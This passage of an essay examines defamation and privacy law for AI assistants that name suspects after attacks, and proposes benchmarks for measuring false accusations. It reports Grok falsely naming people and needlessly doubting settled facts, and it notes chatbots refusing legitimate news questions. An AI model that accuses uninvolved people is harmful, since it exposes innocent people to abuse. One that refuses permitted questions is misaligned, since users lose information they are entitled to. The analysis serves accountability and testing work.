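### Richard Jewell and accurate reports of suspicion

On July 27, 1996, Richard Jewell, a security guard at Centennial Olympic Park in Atlanta, noticed an abandoned knapsack and alerted an officer. It contained a bomb, and Jewell helped move people away before it exploded. Three days later The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the FBI suspected him of planting it. For 88 days, reporters camped outside the apartment he shared with his mother, until the Justice Department announced that he was no longer a suspect. Eric Rudolph later admitted to the bombing.

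Jewell sued the newspaper in 1997, and the Georgia courts required him to prove actual malice. Judge Johnson (2001), in *Atlanta Journal-Constitution v. Jewell*, counted ten interviews and a photo shoot between the bombing and the first accusation. The appeals court agreed that these appearances had made Jewell a public figure in the controversy over the park's safety. Judge Dillard (2011), in *Bryant v. Cox Enterprises, Inc.*, notes that Jewell's employer had scheduled television interviews for him and that he reluctantly agreed to them. A witness who talks to reporters after an attack could also have to prove actual malice instead of negligence, which is easier to prove.

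The 2011 ruling rejected Jewell's claim over articles saying that investigators believed he had, or might have, planted the bomb. Investigators did suspect him at the time, so the articles were substantially true even though the suspicion was wrong. Jewell argued that the newspaper was in effect accusing him itself. Dillard disagreed because a reasonable reader would have understood from the rest of the articles that the investigation was at an early stage. One article said that Jewell had not been charged, cited an official who thought the investigation was moving away from him, and quoted a neighbor who called the allegation "bull".

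Another statement came closer to breaking the law. The newspaper wrote that investigators believed Jewell had also made an anonymous 911 call about the bomb. By August 4 the evidence pointed the other way, and one of the reporters later admitted that she had doubted it by then. The article survived the legal challenge because it included reasons for doubt. It mentioned reports that the caller's voice didn't match Jewell's, and that Jewell had a Southern drawl while the caller had no apparent accent.

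An AI summary could easily lose this protection by keeping "investigators believe Jewell planted the bomb" but dropping the neighbor, the lack of a charge and the drawl, which helped make the articles lawful. The statement was also true only for a time. On October 27, the day after the government cleared Jewell, an assistant could have found an August article and falsely written that investigators still believed he did it. A court could ask whether the answer kept the original context and whether the system checked that investigators still suspected him.

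Police suspicion also has to be real. The newspaper could defend reporting that investigators suspected Jewell, but police did not suspect Mallinson, so nobody could defend a claim that they did in the same way.

Jewell did get money from other news organizations. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jewell case fallout includes lawsuits settlements hearings* cites a Wall Street Journal report that NBC paid him more than $500,000, and says that CNN settled on confidential terms. His family continued the newspaper case after he died in 2007. It effectively ended after 15 years when Georgia's supreme court declined to hear it, according to the Reporters Committee's *Georgia's highest court won't review Jewell libel case*.

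The parties spent part of that time fighting over the newspaper's confidential sources. The trial judge ordered two reporters to jail until they revealed their sources, but the appeals court threw out the order. An assistant that searches the public web has no confidential informants to protect. Its logs, if the company kept them, could show exactly which pages it had read.

### The English public interest defense

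English law is more favorable to the accused person. The defendant normally has to prove that a damaging statement was true, and public figures don't have to prove actual malice. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, recognized a public interest defense in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999) to leave room for serious journalism. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, had sued over an article that accused him of misleading parliament. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judges to consider. The newspaper couldn't use the defense, largely because it had left out Reynolds's own explanation.

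The table turns each factor into a question about Grok's post naming Christi Hill as an officer in the Nowak footage.

| Factor in *Reynolds* | Question about the post |
|---|---|
| Seriousness of the allegation | What might happen to Hill if the name was wrong? |
| Public concern | Did people need names to debate how the police had treated Nowak? |
| Source | Who had identified her, and how could they have known? |
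| Steps to verify | Did the system look for a statement from the police? |
| Status of the information | Had any official body named the officers? |
| Urgency | Would anyone have come to harm if the answer had waited? |
| Seeking comment | Had anyone asked Hill or her former employer? |
| The accused person's side | Did the post include anything in her favor, such as the fact that she had left the force? |
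| Tone | Did the post state her name as fact or raise it as a question? |
| Circumstances and timing | Was an angry crowd already looking for the officers? |

The post does badly on most of these. It wasn't urgent, because a court had already jailed Nowak's killer and nobody needed the officers' names to stay safe.

An agent with access to email could ask an accused person for comment, but the person is unlikely to reply within seconds. This delay is better treated as a reason not to name anyone than as an excuse a company might offer for doing so, since a reporter who can't reach the accused can also wait. Channel Seven named Benjamin Cohen without waiting, and it later settled with him.

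Parliament replaced the Reynolds defense with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. A defendant must now show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Judges look at all the circumstances and must make allowance for editorial judgment. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the UK Supreme Court said that the ten Reynolds factors were not a checklist under the new law, though some may still help show whether a belief was reasonable.

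Section 4 also protects an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the claimant, even if the publisher hasn't verified what each side alleges. This might cover an assistant that neutrally described a public argument between two politicians. It would probably not cover one that named Hill, because she wasn't in a dispute with anyone until strangers accused her.

The requirement of a reasonable belief is hard to apply to an AI company. An editor can explain in court why she thought readers needed a story. xAI's staff probably never saw the post about Hill, so at most they believed that running a bot like Grok was in the public interest. No English court appears to have decided whether such a general belief is enough, or whether a company's settings for its software count as editorial judgment.

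### True answers that invade privacy

In England, naming a suspect can be unlawful even when the name is correct. Bloomberg obtained a confidential letter from a British law enforcement body and reported that it was investigating a businessman, whom the courts call ZXC. He sued for misuse of private information, a claim that doesn't depend on whether the report was false. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that a person under criminal investigation can, as a starting point, reasonably expect information about the investigation to stay private until they are charged. The judges were concerned that people tend to treat suspicion as guilt, and that an innocent person's reputation may never recover.

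This is only a starting point, and the public interest in a particular investigation can outweigh it. An English newspaper that reported police suspicions about someone in Jewell's position might argue that a deadly bombing at the Olympics was exceptional, but it would have to persuade a court. The Atlanta newspaper only had to show that its reports of suspicion were substantially true.

The ruling creates a risk that better fact-checking can't remove. Grok gave a false name in the crocodile enclosure case, but the arrested man's real name could also have exposed xAI to a claim if police hadn't yet charged him. The same problem would arise if an AI agent worked out from public records whom the police were investigating. A developer therefore has to check whether police have charged the person and, if not, who made the investigation public. No English court appears to have applied the ruling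 to an AI system's answer.

### Continuing after a warning

Rebecca Scofield, a history professor at the University of Idaho, had never met the four students whom Bryan Kohberger murdered in Moscow, Idaho, on November 13, 2022, and she was in Portland, Oregon, at the time. Ashley Guillard, a Texan who read tarot cards on TikTok, accused her of ordering the murders to hide an affair with one of the victims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) quotes videos from as early as November 25, 12 days after the killings. Guillard posted more than 100 videos and went to the police only after accusing Scofield in public.

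Scofield's lawyer sent Guillard letters demanding that she stop. On December 13 Guillard showed one in a video and said she didn't have to listen to it. Two weeks later the police said they did not believe Scofield was involved, and at the end of the month they arrested Kohberger. Guillard then said that Scofield had "connected with Kohberger" on the day of the murders. East Idaho News' *Tarot TikToker must pay $10M to professor she accused in Moscow murders* reports that Guillard's accusations continued until August 2025, two months after Kohberger pleaded guilty.

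Judge Raymond Patricco ruled in June 2024 that Guillard, whose only evidence was her tarot readings, had defamed Scofield. He thought Guillard's persistence after Kohberger's arrest indicated that she should at least have known her claims were false. When he allowed Scofield to seek punitive damages, he also relied on Guillard's conduct after she was warned.

On February 27, 2026, a jury awarded Scofield $10 million. KIVI-TV's *Psychic TikTok influencer ordered to pay $10M in damages* reports that $6.5 million was for the murder accusation and $3.5 million for the invented affair. According to Richert, of Idaho Education News, Scofield's lawyers had asked for $1 million in compensation and left the punitive amount to the jury, which awarded $2.5 million in compensation and $7.5 million in punitive damages. Guillard had tried to persuade the jury that she believed everything she said.

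A warning that a story is false changes what the publisher knows, and even a denial from the accused is a reason to check. A denial is weak evidence, since a guilty person would probably deny the accusation too. The police statement about Scofield was much stronger evidence, and the arrest of someone else was stronger still. Wally Butts and his daughter told the Saturday Evening Post before publication that its story was false, and Harlan suggested that ignoring these warnings might have been enough to prove actual malice.

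A newspaper usually hears from the person it has accused only after printing the story. American courts judge actual malice at the time of publication, so a later refusal to correct the story proves little about what the newspaper knew when it published. An assistant, however, writes a new answer each time someone asks. If Hill had complained to xAI at 4 p.m., any answer accusing her at 5 would have come after a warning. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google relies partly on such warnings, but no court has yet made a final decision on that argument.

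The comparison with Guillard is limited because she read the letters and chose to continue, whereas a complaint to an AI company may go to its legal department while the model keeps producing the accusation until somebody changes the system. A court would need to know when the complaint arrived, how soon anyone with the power to act read it, and when the accusation stopped. Whether the company had tested other wordings of the question would also matter, because blocking the answer to "Who are the officers?" may not block the answer to "Was it Christi Hill?"

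None of these rulings sets a deadline for an AI company to act on a complaint. The abuse of Hill grew within hours, so a weekly review of complaints would have come too late to help her. A company could withhold an accusation as soon as it received a credible complaint, then check whether the accusation was true. If it found that a court had convicted the person, it could restore the name the same day. If it never restored names, guilty people could use complaints to hide true reports.

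The law can also require a publisher to notice new facts without being told about them. In 2022 an English judge accepted that section 4 had protected the journalist Carole Cadwalladr when she gave a talk about the businessman Arron Banks. But the judge found that the protection ended a year after the talk, which was still online, because official findings had changed what was known. An assistant with web search can look for such findings every time it answers, so its developer would struggle to explain why it was still accusing someone the police had publicly cleared.

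## Testing a system before the next crisis

Before the next attack, a company can find out whether its assistant accuses innocent people, instead of learning it afterward from someone like Christi Hill. Ordinary news tests are little help, because most of their questions are about facts that reporters have already established. A better test would be to give the assistant the web as it stood an hour after a real attack, ask who did it, and check every person it names.

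### What existing news tests measure

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries ran one of the largest tests, putting 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common was poor sourcing, in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of the answers the BBC received that had a significant problem fell from 51% in that round to 37% in this one.

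Some of the mistakes came from old information. More than a month after Pope Francis died, three of the assistants told broadcasters that he was still pope, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. The assistants also had trouble with changing facts. 47% of the answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

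The organizers had to choose their questions well in advance, so they included fewer stories that were still developing. Their ratings also don't separate false accusations from other serious mistakes, so a journalist could give the same rating to an answer that got a tariff wrong and one that named the wrong killer. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to its press release (EBU, 2025), but no 2026 repeat seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July.

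Automated tests are easier to repeat. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had a language model write questions from recent articles by about 100 reputable outlets, and checked 200 of them by hand. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with the researchers' search software but 40% with Anthropic's own, while GPT-5.2 scored 74% with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's. These comparisons are rough because the researchers couldn't control how much the companies' systems searched. Still, developers should test the product people use as well as the model inside it.

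Zhang and colleagues left out questions whose answers might change as events unfolded, and are working on a separate test for those. They also found that models without internet access could answer 3.5% to 21.5% of the questions. Many leading models correctly named the CIA as the US agency that had struck a dock in Venezuela, apparently because it has a long history of covert operations. The benchmark counts this answer as correct, but the same kind of reasoning could lead a model to accuse a murder victim's husband because husbands are often guilty.

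### Recording the web before the facts are known

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the early hours. It gave 22 models evidence from up to three days before a news event, up to the day itself and up to three days after it. The models had to judge whether claims about the event were real, fake or ambiguous. In one version of the test, "ambiguous" was the right answer whenever a human expert couldn't have settled the claim from the same evidence, which was the case for 84% of the 4,392 claims in the earliest set. By the day of the headline, an expert could settle about 96% of the claims that turned out to be true or false.

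Tests involving an attack need much shorter intervals, such as one, six and 24 hours. But Utah's governor named Tyler Robinson almost 44 hours after the Kirk shooting, so all three snapshots would come too early to show whether an assistant gives a confirmed name. Testers should add a snapshot after each important official announcement, including the release of photographs without names, since several of the false accusations followed such a release.

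It's very hard to reconstruct these snapshots later. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded what four search services returned every two days for 150 questions about future events. Once the outcomes were known, they ran the same searches again, using date filters to exclude anything published after the original searches. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results almost revealed the outcome. A page can keep its original date after someone rewrites it, as when a preview of a game becomes a report of the score. An article first published as "Police hunt gunman" could later contain the gunman's name. The filters also drop undated pages that people could have read at the time.

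*OWE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar leak. A model predicting the outcomes of 150 questions beat the prediction market when only a date filter restricted its searches, but only matched the market when it could see just old versions of pages. Even the old versions don't preserve the order in which a search engine would have listed them, which matters because models tend to rely on what they read first.

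Recording search results live, as Tao and colleagues did, preserves their order but covers only the searches someone thought to run. An assistant that adds a suspect's name to its search would find nothing recorded. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) avoids this by letting an agent run any search on an archive of about 20 million news pages, which a crawler saved before a cutoff date, and old versions of Wikipedia articles. But an archive of news sites and Wikipedia would miss the posts on X where many false accusations start. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, is a poor substitute because it limits how fast anyone can use it and gives errors for pages it never saved, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out.

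A replay test needs both live search results and a searchable archive that includes social media posts. Recording has to start automatically within minutes of the first reports. It should also cover more than one search service, because Tao and colleagues found that switching search services could affect a forecast's accuracy more than switching models.

Models that finished training after the attack pose another problem, since their training data may name the attacker. Tao and colleagues test a model only on questions that opened after its release. Xu and colleagues replace real names with invented ones and check whether the model's answers change. Replacing names would also keep the archive from preserving false accusations against real people. It wouldn't always hide the event, though, since a model could probably identify the Kirk shooting from the other details.

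### Scoring every person an answer names

At each snapshot, testers would ask a neutral question ("Who did it?"), a direct one ("Did X do it?") and a leading one ("Why did X do it?"). X should sometimes be the person in the rumor, sometimes the real culprit and sometimes a bystander nobody has accused. If X were always innocent, an assistant could pass by denying everything. The assistant should answer in its own words rather than choose from a list. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) cites a test in which models picked the current answer from a list but often wrote an outdated one when they had no list.

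Reviewers would then list everyone the answer names or makes identifiable, for example by mentioning a former job. For each person, they would record whether the answer accuses, clears or just mentions them, and whether the evidence available at that hour supported what it said about them. A correct guess in the first hour should still count as an unsupported accusation, because the same guesswork could name an innocent person next time.

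Four measures cover most of what matters:

- The false naming rate is the share of answers that link an uninvolved person to the act. "X may be the attacker" counts, but "police say X was not involved" doesn't.
- The naming delay is the time between a reliable identification and the assistant's first answer that includes it.
- The omission rate is the share of relevant confirmed facts that the answer leaves out, such as an arrest.
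- The needless doubt rate is the share of settled facts that the answer hedges or denies, as Grok did with Kirk's death.

Improving one of these can make another worse. The table compares four versions of an assistant, using invented figures.

| What the assistant does | False naming rate | Naming delay | Confirmed facts left out | Settled facts doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the name that most pages give | 8% | None | 5% | 3% |
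| Calls every claim "unconfirmed" | 8% | None | 5% | 60% |
| Never names a private person | 0% | Never gives the name | 25% | 3% |
| Waits for an official identification | 0.5% | 20 minutes | 8% | 4% |

A system that calls every claim "unconfirmed" still names the wrong person just as often, and it makes readers doubt claims they should believe. Waiting for officials to name someone appears to work best here, but it would not if police falsely accused someone, as they did Camden Lee.

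A single overall score would hide these differences. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time and Western ones 24%. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, and a refusal does not accuse anyone. A toolkit by the EBU and BBC sensibly lists refusing a legitimate news question and sounding overconfident as separate faults.

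The tests by the broadcasters, Zhang, Xu and Tao don't measure how often an answer accuses an uninvolved person, so a good score on any of them doesn't show that an assistant is safe to ask about a killer. Other benchmarks might measure this.

### Why 300 clean answers prove little

Suppose a developer collects 300 answers and finds no false accusations. If the answers are independent and the true false naming rate is p, the chance of this result is

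(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A system that falsely accuses someone in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires about 300 independent answers without a false accusation. By the usual 95% standard, passing therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 10,000 false accusations per million answers. A system with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time and still produce 1,000 false accusations per million answers. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 independent answers without a false accusation.

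Checking whether a fix worked also takes many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need nearly 4,700 independent answers from each version of the system.

And 300 questions about one attack aren't independent. They all draw on much the same pages and the same rumors. If nobody happened to post a convincing false name after that attack, the assistant could pass all 300 without ever facing the problem. If somebody did, it might fail most of them. Statisticians estimate how many independent answers a grouped sample is worth with a formula:

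effective number = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per event − 1) × r)

Here r measures how alike the results for one event are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If r is 0.1, which is only a guess, 300 answers about one attack provide as much information as about 10 independent answers. If none of them contained a false accusation, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Ten answers about each of 30 attacks provide as much information as about 158 independent answers, so finding no false accusations among them would lower that limit to roughly 2%.

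Adding events therefore helps far more than adding new wordings of the same question. There won't be many well-recorded attacks at first, so developers could add plane crashes, fires and disappearances, along with invented events like the ones Shah and Ozgur built. They should also publish the result for each event, because an average over 30 attacks could hide one in which the assistant accused the same man in half its answers.

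### What people would otherwise have read

Even a well-measured false naming rate is hard to judge by itself. If an assistant names the wrong person in 2% of answers, it matters whether its users would otherwise have read a careful newspaper or a thread full of accusations.

The NPR and NewsGuard test is useful because it compared chatbots with search engines on the same questions. Huo explains that the researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories and put all 30 to six chatbots and four search engines. Abu-Fadel reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7%, while the search engines failed to do so on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%.

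NPR was fairly generous to the search engines, because it counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A page with one accurate link passed, even though a reader might have clicked on another. The chatbots still did better than the search engines, but the AI search summaries did not. The 180 answers came from only 15 stories, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

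NewsGuard had already fact-checked every one of those stories, so the chatbots had an advantage they wouldn't have in the first hour after an attack. Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest.

A replay test could apply NPR's approach to accusations. At each snapshot, reviewers would score the assistant's answers for false names, and would score the first page of search results, the most-viewed posts on X and the front pages of a few newsrooms in the same way. If a third of the popular posts accuse an innocent man and the assistant does so in 2% of its answers, someone who asks the assistant instead of reading X is much better off, but someone who asks it instead of reading a newspaper that named nobody is worse off. More Americans turn first to a news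 organization than to a chatbot, so the comparison should include newsrooms.

This approach judges the assistant by what it does for its readers. The accused man has more reason to care about the total number of accusations, and a 2% false naming rate across a million answers means 20,000 false accusations. Developers should therefore publish the false naming rate as well as how it compares with the alternatives.

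### What incident records miss

Real accusations can reveal problems that a test misses, and the AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI. An accusation usually gets into such a record only if somebody sees the answer, realizes it is false and persuades a reporter to write about it. This is far more likely with Grok's public replies than with private chats.

This can badly distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two assistants each make 1,000 false accusations after an attack, one in public posts and the other in private chats. If reporters find one in 20 of the public accusations but only one in 1,000 of the private ones, they will find 50 from the first assistant and one from the second. Readers also can't tell from the number of entries how many people an AI system has accused, since the database treats the whole Kirk episode as one incident.

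The records are much more useful as a source of test cases. Based on Mallinson's case, developers could test an assistant with a false claim that news organizations have confirmed a name. Based on Kozak's, they could test it with an article that mentions both a witness and an unnamed suspect. Developers should withhold some cases from the engineers who fix the system, who may otherwise block one famous name without solving the underlying problem.

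A company could correct for the bias by checking its own private answers. After each major attack, it could take a random sample of the answers people received, remove details that identify the users, and have outside reviewers score them with the same four measures. If it published the number of answers reviewed and the number of false accusations, outsiders could compare a private chatbot with Grok.
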